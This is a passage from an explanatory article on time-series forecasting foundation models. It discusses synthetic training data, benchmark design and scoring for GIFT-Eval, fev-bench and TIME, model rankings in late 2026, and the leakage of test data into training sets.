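Synthetic series can also include covariates, which most public datasets lack. For t0-alpha, the first model in their t0 family, Meyer, Sole and colleagues generated networks of series in which some influence others, and then chose at random which ones to forecast and which to use as covariates. In another collection, they added the effects of invented events such as closures, along with decoy covariates that had no effect, so that the model would also learn when to ignore a covariate. The model's training mix changed as it went on:

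| t0-alpha's training data | Series (millions) | Values to forecast (billions) | Share of draws at the start | Share of draws at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval set without the climate data | 2.97 | 24.9 | 12% | 8% |
| Mixtures of real series | 10.0 | 21.2 | 39% | 26% |
| Gaussian processes | 10.0 | 81.9 | 39% | 26% |
| Networks of series | 1.0 | 22.5 | 9% | 36% |
| Invented covariate effects | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% | 4% |

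By the end of t0-alpha's training, only 8% of the draws were unmixed real series. Ansari and colleagues varied the share of synthetic KernelSynth data in Chronos's training from 0% to 100% and found that accuracy improved most consistently at around 10%, while larger shares tended to make it worse. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since t0-alpha's programs produce more kinds of series and Chronos did not use covariates, but there is no agreed mix of real and synthetic data.

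Some models train on no real time series. The best known is TabPFN-TS, which Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025) present in *From Tables to Time*. It is built on TabPFN-v2, a model for filling in tables that was trained on millions of artificial tables and no time series. To forecast, TabPFN-TS turns a series into a table with one row per time step. The columns hold the step's position in the series, calendar facts such as the hour and the day of the week, any cycles that a program detects in the history, and covariates such as holidays. The last column holds the value, which is blank for future steps, and the model fills in the blanks.

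In 2025 tests on GIFT-Eval, TabPFN-TS came close behind the leading foundation models and matched some much larger ones. But in September 2026, Meyer, Sole and colleagues ranked it 17th of 18 models, one place below TempoPFN, which also trained only on synthetic series. Its error was still 46% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's, and 19% higher than that of the leader, TimesFM-3. So a model can achieve most of the leader's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast without training on real data, though the best models all use some.

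TabPFN-TS had the best overall score on 28 fev-bench tasks with covariates whose future values were known. This is limited evidence for training on synthetic data, because TabPFN-TS was the only model compared that could use those covariates directly. It also can't continue a trend beyond the range of values in the history, so if sales have risen steadily from 100 to 200, it will not forecast 210.

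The quality of the program that generates synthetic data also matters. ForecastPFN, an earlier model, trained only on synthetic series with preset trends and daily, monthly and yearly cycles. A version of Chronos trained only on KernelSynth data was significantly more accurate than ForecastPFN and also beat several methods trained on real data.

### Does more data help?

The effect of more data is hard to separate from the effects of a larger model and longer training. Das and colleagues trained TimesFM models with 17, 70 and 200 million parameters and found that errors fell steadily with more computation. All three models trained on the same data, so this is evidence for bigger models and longer training. Ansari and colleagues also found that larger versions of Chronos trained on the same data were more accurate. Shi and colleagues report that Time-MoE improved with both model size and the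 amount of training.

Rasul and colleagues fitted a curve to show how Lag-Llama's error changed with the amount of training data. However, they measured the error on held-out parts of the datasets used for training, so the curve can't show whether more data helps with unfamiliar series.

Wang and colleagues varied the amount of synthetic data used before fine-tuning their model on each long-horizon dataset. They conclude that more data leads to better forecasts, but the first billion values did not help on every dataset. The mean squared error fell from 0.401 to 0.376 on ETTm1 and from 0.487 to 0.461 on ETTh1, but rose from 0.376 to 0.403 on ETTh2 and from 0.193 to 0.199 on the electricity data.

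Comparisons between models suggest that the number of values in a model's training data is a poor guide to its accuracy. The Chronos paper describes Moirai's training data, LOTSA, as significantly larger than Chronos's, which is true only if LOTSA has 231 billion values and not 27.6 billion. Chronos still did better than Moirai on 27 datasets that Chronos had not trained on, even though many of them were in Moirai's training data. The two models also differ in design, so this doesn't prove that the extra data were useless. But if most of the extra data were climate records, they may have made little difference to forecasts of sales or traffic.

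There is better evidence that variety helps. When Das and colleagues trained TimesFM without the synthetic series, its accuracy hardly changed on the hourly ETT data, because the model still had plenty of real hourly data to train on. Accuracy fell on the 15-minute ETT data and on the Monash datasets, many of which have frequencies that are rare in the training data. Ansari and colleagues similarly found that training Chronos on their mixtures, which combine existing patterns in new ways but add no new measurements, made little difference on datasets it had already been trained on but improved forecasts on new ones.

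Karaouli and colleagues take this further with their argument that a model's zero-shot skill depends on the domains in its training data. They tested three foundation models partly on four artificial datasets, whose series had 2,688 half-hourly values. Two of these datasets combined waves that fit together into a regular cycle. The other two combined waves with unrelated lengths, so the models often couldn't see a complete cycle in the 512 past values they received. These are the average errors for the next 128 values:

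| Model | Regular waves (D1) | Regular waves (D2) | Irregular waves (D3) | Irregular waves (D4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiReX | 0.11 | 0.29 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| TimesFM | 0.13 | 0.15 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| TimeGPT | 0.89 | 0.80 | 1.86 | 1.30 |

All three models did worse on the irregular waves, but those series are harder for any method because part of the pattern is missing from the history. The experiment has no baseline to show how much harder they are. Changing the models' training data would test the claim directly, but Karaouli and colleagues did not do this.

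The home electricity data, on which a small network beat a fine-tuned TimesFM, don't settle the question either. The Chronos corpus already includes 5,560 series of smart meter readings from London, and the GIFT-Eval pretraining set has several collections from homes. But most of those data are hourly or half-hourly, while Karaouli and colleagues used daily totals from one home. A model may therefore have trained on a lot of "energy" data but little that resembles this series. The domain labels in the tables above are probably too coarse to predict where a model will do well.

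A more convincing experiment would train the same model several times, leaving out one domain or frequency each time, and test each version on the one it hadn't seen. Developers have an incentive to do this kind of work, because training on a trillion values wastes money if most of them are redundant. Meyer, Sole and colleagues discarded most of the GIFT-Eval set, and *Loss-Guided Pretraining Data Selection for Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) looks for a systematic way to choose which stretches of a collection to train on.

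## How are the new general benchmarks built, and what do they show?

The long-horizon datasets cover too few domains to show reliably whether a foundation model can forecast unfamiliar series. Since 2024, researchers have released several broader benchmarks for these models. The best known are GIFT-Eval from Salesforce, fev-bench from Amazon, and TIME from researchers at several universities and Datadog. Datadog also built BOOM, a large benchmark for a single domain. Developers usually test their own models on the three general benchmarks and submit the scores to a public ranking.

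### GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval came out in October 2024 with 23 datasets from seven domains. Aksu and colleagues give its size as 144,000 series and 177 million values, although their detailed tables add up to 158 million. The series are recorded at ten frequencies, from every ten seconds to once a year.

The last 10% of each dataset is for testing, and models that need training on the dataset can use the rest. In the long-horizon collection, test windows move forward one step at a time, so they overlap heavily. In GIFT-Eval, each window starts where the previous one ended.

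Aksu and colleagues kept the usual horizons for well-known datasets such as M4. For the others, they set a short horizon based on frequency and domain, and for many they added medium and long horizons 10 and 15 times the short one. For data recorded every ten seconds, the horizons are 60, 600 and 900 steps, or 10, 100 and 150 minutes.

Several datasets appear at more than one frequency, so there are 55 combinations of dataset and frequency. Each has a short-horizon task, and 21 also have a medium and a long one, which makes 97 tasks. So 42 of the 97 tasks reuse another task's data at a longer horizon. Shchur and colleagues, who built fev-bench, object to this because such tasks are correlated and the extra ones add little information.

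The weight of each kind of data depends on the unit of counting. The table gives Shchur and colleagues' dataset counts for seven of the ten frequencies.

| Frequency | Series | Values (millions) | Datasets (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Monthly | 51,443 | 11.4 | 5 |
| Daily | 38,625 | 11.5 | 15 |
| Hourly | 3,454 | 22.3 | 13 |
| Every 15 minutes | 528 | 52.5 | 4 |
| Every 5 minutes | 2,074 | 49.1 | 4 |
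| Every 10 seconds | 22 | 0.2 | 2 |

Monthly series make up 36% of the series in GIFT-Eval but only 7% of the values. Five-minute series make up 1.4% of the series but 31% of the values, because they average about 24,000 values each, compared with about 220 for monthly series. An average over series would mostly measure how well a model forecasts slow economic data, while an average over values would mostly measure how well it forecasts electricity and traffic.

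Aksu and colleagues avoid both by weighting all 97 tasks equally, but this has odd effects too. The 24,000 quarterly series count as one task, while the 22 ten-second series count as six, because they come from two datasets that are each tested at three horizons.

Giving each task equal weight also limits the influence of M4, a 2018 competition whose answers have been public ever since. GIFT-Eval's 99,974 economic and financial series match M4's 100,000 at every frequency, except that 26 yearly series are missing. M4 therefore supplies about 69% of the series in this 2024 benchmark but only six of its 97 tasks.

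### From errors to a ranking

GIFT-Eval scores a model's median forecast with MASE and its predicted distribution with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which compares that distribution with the value that occurred. GIFT-Eval approximates CRPS with the quantile loss at nine levels, summed over all series and steps in a dataset and divided by the sum of the actual values.

As a result, large series dominate a dataset's CRPS. Suppose one shop sells 1,000 items and another sells 10, and a model's median forecasts are 900 and 20. At the 50% level, the score is (100 + 10) / (1,000 + 10), or about 0.11, even though the forecast for the small shop is double its actual sales. MASE would scale each shop's error by that shop's history, so the small shop's error would also matter.

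The next step is to divide the model's error on each task by the error of the seasonal naive forecast on the same task. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

$$\text{Score}=\left(\frac{E_1}{N_1}\times\frac{E_2}{N_2}\times\dots\times\frac{E_{97}}{N_{97}}\right)^{1/97}$$

Here *E* is the model's error on a task and *N* is the seasonal naive error. Suppose there are two tasks, and the model's error is half the naive error on one and twice the naive error on the other. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their geometric mean is 1, so the model scores the same as the naive forecast overall.

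The arithmetic mean of the same ratios is 1.25, which makes the model look 25% worse than the naive forecast. If we divide the naive errors by the model's errors instead, the ratios are 2 and 0.5 and their arithmetic mean is again 1.25, so the naive forecast now looks 25% worse than the model. With the geometric mean, the choice of baseline cannot change the ranking.

The overall score treats all proportional gains alike. Cutting a ratio from 0.02 to 0.01 on an easy task improves it as much as cutting a ratio from 1 to 0.5 on a hard one. Halving the error on any one of the 97 tasks improves the score by about 0.7%, so a 1% gap between two leading models could come largely from one task.

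At the launch of GIFT-Eval, Salesforce reported that PatchTST, which trains separately on each dataset, was the best of 17 methods. The best foundation model, Salesforce's own Moirai Large, came second.

### BOOM and fev-bench

Datadog released BOOM in 2025 together with its Toto model. BOOM contains 2,807 series and about 350 million values, roughly twice as many values as GIFT-Eval, but all of them come from Datadog's monitoring of its own computer systems. It therefore doesn't meet the requirement of covering many domains, though it may be useful to companies that run large computer systems.

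Shchur and colleagues built fev-bench from some of BOOM's data and datasets from the Monash archive, GIFT-Eval, Kaggle and collections for particular fields. It has 100 tasks from 96 datasets in seven domains. Its main novelty is that 46 tasks have covariates, which other general benchmarks omit. For example, fev-bench restores the covariates that earlier collections had left out of the M5 and Rossmann sales data.

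Most datasets in fev-bench have a single horizon, chosen to suit the application, such as 30 days for daily retail sales. This reduces the problem of correlated tasks found in GIFT-Eval, but fev-bench's 96 datasets still include several versions of the same data. For example, M5 appears by day, week and month in the task list that Meyer, Sole and colleagues give in their report on the t0 models.

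Shchur and colleagues measure the accuracy of quantile forecasts with the *scaled quantile loss*, which divides each series' quantile loss by the same historical error as MASE. This scaling prevents a large shop's sales from dominating a small shop's, which can happen with GIFT-Eval's CRPS. They then compute two overall figures.

The *skill score* is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios. A skill score of 40% means the model's error is typically 40% below that of the seasonal naive forecast. Before averaging, each ratio is limited to between 0.01 and 100 so that one extreme result can't determine the ranking.

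The *win rate* is the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen competitor on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half a win. It does not depend on the size of each win. Suppose model A has error ratios of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 on three tasks, and model B has 0.8 on all three. B wins two of the three tasks, but A has the better skill score, 26% against 20%, because of its large win on the first task.

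These are the main results for quantile forecasts when Shchur and colleagues tested the models:

| Method | Skill score | Win rate | Seconds per 100 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 47.3% | 91.4% | 0.8 |
| TiRex (NXAI) | 42.6% | 83.3% | 0.2 |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | 42.2% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| TabPFN-TS (Prior Labs) | 41.5% | 69.7% | 109.4 |
| FlowState (IBM) | 39.9% | 73.3% | 2.3 |
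| TFT, a neural network trained on each task | 32.2% | 51.4% | 828.8 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees trained on each task | 23.0% | 34.4% | 29.5 |
| Combination of statistical methods | 20.7% | 45.5% | 146.9 |
| Seasonal naive forecast | 0% | 19.6% | 0.5 |

Chronos-2 had the highest skill score and the highest win rate, and it came from the same company as the benchmark. TabPFN-TS had a higher skill score than FlowState but a lower win rate.

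The win rate also depends on which models are in the comparison. When Meyer, Sole and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer competitors in September 2026, Chronos-2's win rate had fallen to 81.2%. Its skill score was still 47.3%, because the seasonal naive forecast had not changed.

### Would the ranking survive other tasks?

If model A beats model B on 55 of 100 tasks, B might have won on a different 100. To estimate how much the choice of tasks matters, Shchur and colleagues use the *bootstrap*. They draw 100 tasks at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, so some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. They then recalculate the win rate and repeat this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

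If A wins 55 of 100 comparisons with B, the interval runs from about 45% to 65%, which includes 50%, so A may be no better than B. If A wins 65, the interval runs from about 56% to 74%, which is good evidence that A is better. On fev-bench, the intervals showed that Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of the other models in the original comparison, while TiRex and TimesFM 2.5 could easily have ranked in the opposite order.

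The same method is less reliable on GIFT-Eval because it treats every task as independent. A model that forecasts a dataset well over a short horizon will probably also forecast it well over a long one, so the intervals will tend to be too narrow unless the program draws whole datasets instead of single tasks.

Shchur and colleagues also checked whether the ranking depended on the domains with the most tasks. The order of the models hardly changed when they gave either every domain or every frequency group the same total weight.

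### Are foundation models really more accurate?

In August 2026 Hyndman wrote that foundation models have changed how people produce forecasts, but that nobody has shown they are more accurate in general. The fev-bench results are fairly strong evidence against his second claim, at least for its 100 tasks. Shchur and colleagues tested automatic versions of exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, and a combination of statistical methods. Chronos-2's typical error was about a third lower than the combination's. TiRex, which cannot use covariates, still had an error 28% lower, so covariates do not explain the whole gap. The combination failed on four tasks, and the benchmark scored these as seasonal naive forecasts, but this made little difference to its overall score. The comparison doesn't show how well an experienced analyst would do with the same methods and time to study each series.

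Covariates made a large difference to the models that could use them. On the 42 tasks whose covariates change over time, Chronos-2's skill score was 40.9% without them and 47.0% with them, so they cut its error by about 10%. TabPFN-TS went from 34.1% to 42.5%. Forecasting several related series together helped very little, raising Chronos-2's score only from 54.4% to 55.0% on the 35 tasks with several target series.

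Covariates improve forecasts on average, but their effect varies widely between tasks. Meyer, Sole and colleagues ran their t0-alpha model with and without covariates on the 30 tasks whose covariates have known future values. The error on German electricity prices fell by 51% when the model received the grid operator's forecasts of demand and of solar and wind power. The error on Rossmann's drugstore sales fell by 43% with promotions, holidays and opening days. But results got worse on 11 of the 30 tasks, by 15% on one of them, and eight covariates for M5 changed the error on weekly and monthly sales by less than 2%.

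On the German price task, they also tested whether the model used the timing of the covariates. Shifting the demand and renewable power forecasts by 16 hours roughly doubled the error, so the model was matching particular hours of demand with particular prices, as a human forecaster would.

### TIME

Most of the data in GIFT-Eval and much of the data in fev-bench had appeared in earlier benchmarks. Qiao and colleagues built TIME from 50 datasets that researchers had rarely or never used in benchmarks. They collected the datasets from government websites, companies, universities, public repositories and forecasting competitions. According to Meyer, Sole and colleagues, TIME's data cover 2020 to 2025.

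A program first filled in missing timestamps and flagged series with too many gaps or too few distinct values. It also replaced extreme values with the previous valid one. A value counted as extreme if it was more than nine times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) from the median of the nearby values.

The program then used the *Ljung-Box test* to find series of pure noise. This test checks whether a series' autocorrelations at several lags are jointly larger than chance would produce. If they are not, past values don't help predict whether the next value will be high or low.

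Removing these series is sensible because every competent model would get the same score on them. The best forecast for pure noise is its average, but the seasonal naive forecast repeats an old random value, so its typical error is about 1.4 times as large. A model that has only learned to forecast the average would therefore score about 0.71. Many models also get relative errors of around 0.7 on real series with weak seasonality, which looks like a 30% improvement over the seasonal naive forecast but may require little skill.

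People then reviewed what the program had flagged, with help from language models. Some decisions depended on what the data meant. For example, counts of free spaces in several car parks may rise and fall together so closely that most of the series are redundant. Economic indicators can also be highly correlated, but Qiao and colleagues wanted to keep those because the correlation is part of how an economy works.

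TIME also sets the horizons separately for each dataset, according to how people would use the forecasts. Frequently recorded series have a short, a medium and a long horizon, while series that are shorter or recorded less often have only one, for a total of 98 tasks. TIME uses the same measures and geometric mean as GIFT-Eval, and adds scores for groups of series with similar patterns. It has no covariates.

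In the first results, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex had the lowest errors of 12 foundation models. Newer versions of TimesFM, Moirai and Chronos all beat their predecessors. Qiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had really improved, not just adapted to the older benchmarks.

They also warn that a forecast can score well and still be useless. In one example, TimesFM 2.5 had a MASE of 0.662 on a series with sharp spikes, even though its forecast missed the shape of the spikes completely. Models often forecast something close to a flat line when a series varies a lot, which keeps the average error down but does not help someone who needs to know when the next spike is coming.

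### The rankings in late 2026

Chronos-2 no longer leads any of the three general benchmarks. The French company Mistral released its Timestral models on 15 October 2026 and announced in *Introducing Timestral* (2026) that the largest one ranked first on all three. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) compares that model with about 30 others. The table converts all their quantile forecast scores into the percentage by which a model's error is lower than the seasonal naive error, so higher is better in every column.

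| Model | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 55.4% | 47.8% | 50.4% |
| t0-gamma (The Forecasting Company) | 54.8% | 46.6% | 49.4% |
| TimesFM 3.0 (Google) | 54.4% | 46.4% | 49.0% |
| Toto 2.0, largest version (Datadog) | 52.4% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| TiRex-2 (NXAI) | 52.2% | Not tested | 45.5% |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 51.5% | 44.4% | 47.3% |
| TimesFM 2.5 (Google) | 51.0% | 43.3% | 42.2% |

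The first three models in the table come in the same order on all three benchmarks. The agreement between GIFT-Eval and fev-bench is weak evidence because they share some data, but the agreement with TIME is more convincing because its data are new.

The order of the other models depends on the benchmark. Toto 2.0 beats Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval and TIME but is almost three points behind it on fev-bench, because it does not accept covariates, as *A Foundation Model for Instruction-Conditioned In-Context Time Series Tasks* points out. On the 42 fev-bench tasks with changing covariates, Meyer, Sole and colleagues give Toto 2.0 a skill score of 38.8%, against 47.0% for Chronos-2. The overall scores imply that Toto 2.0 is slightly ahead on the other 58 tasks, with about 48% against 47.5%.

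TiRex-2 is hard to rank because its developers used differently trained versions for GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. They also entered two versions in GIFT-Eval, where a model is labeled zero-shot only if it has not trained on any of the benchmark's series. The version without that label had an error 2.3% lower than the zero-shot version, a larger gap than the one between Timestral and TimesFM 3.0 on the same measure.

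Larger models are not always much more accurate. Toto 2.0's error on GIFT-Eval fell by only 1.1% when Datadog increased the model from 313 million parameters to 2.5 billion. A version of Timestral with 28 million parameters beat the largest Toto on all three benchmarks. Mistral trained Timestral first on synthetic series alone, and then more briefly on a mixture of real and synthetic ones.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In Petralia and colleagues' comparison on GIFT-Eval, the model Falcon-2.0 ranks fourth by MASE but 21st by CRPS. Its median forecasts are among the best, so its weakness probably lies in the prediction ranges around them.

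### Agents and combinations of models

These comparisons cover single pretrained models, but anyone can submit a method to the public rankings. Some entries are *agents*, in which a language model chooses and runs forecasting methods, and others combine several foundation models. The GIFT-Eval ranking now has many entries of both kinds, and *Timestral* and the t0 report leave most of them out.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *One-Embedding-Fits-All* that combinations do well because no foundation model is best on every kind of series. A program that picks suitable models for each task can therefore beat any single one. Their system, ZooCast, finds examples on which each model does better than the others and turns them into a list of numbers describing that model's strengths. It describes a new series in the same way, finds the models with the most similar lists, and averages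 their forecasts. On GIFT-Eval, ZooCast was more accurate than both the best single model they tested and the average of all the models' forecasts.

The leading entries are often too close to separate. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) tested which entries on the full GIFT-Eval ranking could be distinguished from the leader. The leading group had only three entries by average rank (a model's average position over all the tasks), but 16 or 17 by geometric mean, depending on the test. The larger group included TimesFM 3.0, a single model that anyone can download.

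The two methods can also place the same entry very differently. One entry was 43rd by average rank on MASE but seventh by the geometric mean. This can happen if a model is slightly worse than many others on most tasks and much better on a few. Both positions are valid, but a developer can choose to report the better one.

### Are GIFT-Eval scores levelling off?

Qiao and colleagues wrote in their paper on TIME that progress on GIFT-Eval had visibly slowed. They blamed its reliance on old data and gave the slowdown as a reason to build a new benchmark. The scores for some leading models show what happened afterwards. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 matches the error of the seasonal naive forecast.

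| Model | Date | GIFT-Eval (CRPS) | TIME (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | May 2025 | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Chronos-2 | October 2025 | 0.485 | 0.556 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version | May 2026 | 0.476 | 0.539 |
| TimesFM 3.0 | By September 2026 | 0.456 | 0.536 |
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | October 2026 | 0.446 | 0.522 |

Qiao and colleagues were right that scores on GIFT-Eval levelled off in 2025. Chronos-2's error was only 0.6% lower than TiRex's on GIFT-Eval, compared with 2.9% lower on TIME. The best GIFT-Eval score has since improved by 8%, so the levelling off was temporary and did not mean that models had reached the limit of what is predictable.

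The newer gains could partly come from developers tuning their models to the test sets. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* that repeated use of the same test set encourages this. If tuning were the main cause, errors should have fallen much further on GIFT-Eval than on TIME, but from TiRex to Timestral they fell by about 9% on both. Developers of the latest models could also have tuned to TIME, which was public for part of that period, but they had much less time to do so.

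Zhang, Xiang and colleagues propose altering the test data to make tuning harder. Their method, CaFE, takes a real series from GIFT-Eval or fev-bench and strengthens one property, for example by making its trend steeper. It then compares the change in a model's forecast with the change in the correct answer. A score of 0 means that the forecast changed as it should have, and a score of 1 is what a model would get if its forecast did not change at all.

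The CaFE tests covered seven foundation models, but not Timestral or the t0 models. TimesFM 3.0 had the lowest forecast errors on at least five of the eight time series properties in every set of tests. On real series with a particular property, the model chosen using CaFE did better than the model with the best overall score.

Some models with good benchmark scores still have basic weaknesses. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Stein (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on very simple patterns, such as steady trends, regular cycles and covariates that signal a change in advance. Near-perfect forecasts should have been easy, but the models often failed to produce them. Further training improved Chronos-2 on some patterns and made it worse on others. The models also made too little use of advance signals in real sensor data. A benchmark average can hide such failures because few real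 series consist of one simple pattern.

### How the benchmarks do on the four tests

All three general benchmarks cover many domains, but in different proportions. The table gives Shchur and colleagues' count of the datasets in each domain.

| Domain | GIFT-Eval | TIME | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 16 | 4 | 26 |
| Nature | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Cloud computing | 8 | 3 | 20 |
| Transport | 7 | 4 | 7 |
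| Economics | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Health | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Retail | 4 | 6 | 20 |

Health is the least well covered domain overall. In GIFT-Eval it has about 129,000 values, less than a tenth of 1% of the total. None of the three benchmarks has a category for factories, though IND-Eval, a 2026 benchmark with 187 tasks from energy, manufacturing and transport, partly fills that gap. Petralia and colleagues also tested 15 models on IND-Eval. Timestral came first, with an error about 7% lower than t0-gamma's.

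The benchmarks now contain enough values, and they can separate good models from mediocre ones but not the best from the second best. Adding tasks from unrelated sources would help, but adding series from the same datasets would do little because each task counts only once.

Common rules are the greatest improvement on the long-horizon collection. Each benchmark fixes the datasets, horizons, windows and measures, and the fev-bench software also records each task's full definition with the score. Developers still have some freedom in how they use the GIFT-Eval data. Timestral uses the past covariates in a few of the datasets, t0-alpha ignores them, and Chronos-2 forecasts all the series in a dataset together. Developers also score their own models, unlike entrants to the ImageNet challenge.

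Developers of foundation models use GIFT-Eval more than the other two, and Meyer, Sole and colleagues call it the standard benchmark for such models. Researchers who train a new model on each dataset still often use the long-horizon collection.

The benchmarks differ most in how new their data are. GIFT-Eval consists largely of older public data, and 56 of the 96 datasets in fev-bench had already appeared in tests of foundation models. Almost none of TIME's datasets had been used in such tests when Qiao and colleagues released it, but they are now also public.

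## Can test data be kept out of the training data?

Developers of foundation models train on public time series, so the data in any public benchmark, including TIME, can end up in a model's training set. Information from the test data reaching a model during training is called *leakage*, and it can make the model look better than it would be on series that are new to it.

Meyer and colleagues at Paderborn University distinguish two kinds of leakage. In *direct leakage*, the training data include the test series itself. In *indirect leakage*, they include only related series from the same period. For example, a model might be trained on German share prices up to the end of 2020, which include that spring's stock market crash. If it then forecasts American share prices for the same months, it may reproduce the shape of the crash, although its training data contained no American prices.

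### Few datasets are still unused

Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets used by 22 foundation models published at leading machine learning venues by January 2026. For each of the 401 datasets they found, they recorded whether each team had used it only for training, split it by time between training and testing, or kept it entirely for testing. Only 6% of the datasets, about 24, had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. A zero-shot comparison of all 22 models would have to use those 24 or so.

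Each team chose its data independently, so one model's training data can be another's test data. Lag-Llama and Timer trained on the Monash archive's Australian electricity demand data, Moirai split the same data between training and testing, and Chronos and TimesFM kept them for zero-shot tests. Comparing Chronos with Lag-Llama on these data is unfair because Lag-Llama trained on them, though Chronos's own score may be fair.

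The 6% is a strict count because it excludes any dataset that even one of the 22 models used. A tester who compares only five current models will have more datasets to choose from, but has to know what those five trained on, which is hard to find out.

### One solar dataset in four versions

Datasets change their names, frequencies and scales as people copy them from one collection to another. Meyer and colleagues followed a set of solar power data through four of these copies:

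| Collection | Contents | Frequency | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos corpus | Solar power in all US states | 5 minutes, hourly | Training Chronos |
| Code repository for LSTNet, an older forecasting model | Alabama only | Not stated | Source for GIFT-Eval |
| Monash archive | Alabama only | 10 minutes, weekly | Training Lag-Llama and TinyTimeMixer |
| GIFT-Eval | Alabama only | 10 minutes, hourly, daily, weekly | Testing |

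Chronos therefore seems to have been trained on a finer version of data that GIFT-Eval uses for testing. The TiRex and Toto teams noticed the overlap and left the solar data out of their training sets as a precaution, although the TiRex team noted that it is hard to check whether two copies really match. The team behind Sundial, another foundation model, says it removed all overlaps with GIFT-Eval but doesn't list what it removed.

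A program that looks for identical values can easily miss a copy that has been averaged or converted to another unit. Suppose four readings taken five minutes apart are 4, 6, 5 and 7. Averaging them in pairs gives ten-minute readings of 5 and 6, and dividing by 10 to change the unit gives 0.5 and 0.6. The two versions have no value in common, although they come from the same measurements.

Dataset names are not a reliable way to find overlap between training and test data. The electricity data in the long-horizon collection are also called "ECL" and "ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014". Monash and GluonTS both have a ride-sharing dataset for 2015 and cite the same source, but one contains Lyft rides and the other Uber rides. Meyer and colleagues found that an hourly traffic dataset appears to be in both TimesFM's training data and the Monash tests that TimesFM's developers reported.

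### How much does direct leakage help?

Aksu and colleagues tried to measure this when they built GIFT-Eval. They trained a version of Salesforce's Moirai on a new collection that excluded the benchmark's data, then compared it with the published Moirai, whose training data had included about 0.1% of the benchmark's test data. They compared the two models by *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE), the average error as a percentage of the actual value.

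The difference was sometimes enormous. On traffic data from Seattle, recorded every five minutes, the largest version of Moirai had these errors:

| Horizon | With leakage | Without leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 66% | 83% |
| Medium | 33% | 85% |
| Long | 46% | 81% |

Meyer and colleagues average the results over several datasets and find that leakage lowered the error by 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium ones and 29 at long ones. It lowered the small model's error by 4 points and the large model's by 34, which fits the idea that bigger networks memorise more. These averages may be somewhat unreliable, because six pairs of figures appear under two different datasets in their table, probably through a copying mistake. On taxi data at the medium horizon, the model trained on leaked data did worse at all three sizes. The two Moirai models also trained on different collections,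 so the leaked data were not the only difference between them.

Leakage has also happened by accident. One benchmark of foundation models included three datasets on which TimesFM, TinyTimeMixer and UniTS had trained. Meyer and colleagues estimated that the models with leakage had an advantage of 47% to 184% on those datasets, compared with 0.3% to 14% for the best foundation model on the others. An error can't fall by more than 100%, so these figures presumably show how much higher the other models' errors were. A study of electricity forecasting tested Chronos on Spanish data that were in its training set. Chronos had a symmetric percentage error of 4.9, against 8.1 for the best model that was not a foundation model. Chronos might have been more accurate anyway, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from leakage.

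### Madrid's metro and the crash of 2020

Indirect leakage is easier to study in a controlled experiment, because a researcher can train the same small model twice and change only the dates of the related series. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz (2024) on passenger numbers for metro, bus, road and train travel in Madrid. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained two versions of a model on the bus, road and train series, then used both to forecast the metro series. The first version's training data stopped at the start of the test period, and the second's continued to the end of it.

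The average error was 439 for the first version and 248 for the second, which is 44% lower. The second model had never trained on metro figures, but it had trained on bus and train passenger numbers from the days it was forecasting, which a real forecaster would not have.

This was close to a worst case, since almost all the training series were strongly related to the metro. Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the effect would persist in a more mixed collection. They trained two versions of a small transformer on 484 series, mostly cash withdrawals and tourism figures, and included share indices from Germany, Japan, Brazil and four other countries. For one version the indices stopped in December 2019, before the pandemic, and for the other they continued to December 2020. Both versions then forecast the American S&P 500, which neither had trained on, through 2020.

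| Period of the forecast | Average error, indices to 2019 | Average error, indices to 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 May 2020 | 217 points | 190 points |
| Rest of 2020 | 108.3 points | 108.7 points |

The version with the later data was about 12% more accurate during the crash and no better afterwards, so its advantage was limited to the period of the shared shock. Only about 1,600 of the 205,000 training values carried the leaked information. Meyer and colleagues repeated the training ten times from different random starting points, and the version with leakage was more accurate in eight. But all ten runs tested forecasts of one index through one crash, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

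Researchers also disagree about what counts as a related series. Suppose a model trains on a region's hourly electricity use for March and is then tested on forecasting the daily totals for the same month. Each total is the sum of 24 values in the training data. The TiRex and TimesFM teams treat different frequencies as practically independent, while Meyer and colleagues consider such overlap indirect leakage.

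Similar overlaps may already exist in published results. Four foundation models (Moirai, Time-MoE, Sundial and Toto) use both a Melbourne weather dataset that runs to May 2021 and a dataset of Melbourne pedestrian counts whose test period is April 2020. Weather affects how many people walk, but Meyer and colleagues call the overlap a theoretical risk because nobody has measured its effect on the scores.

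### Rain gauges that Chronos had trained on

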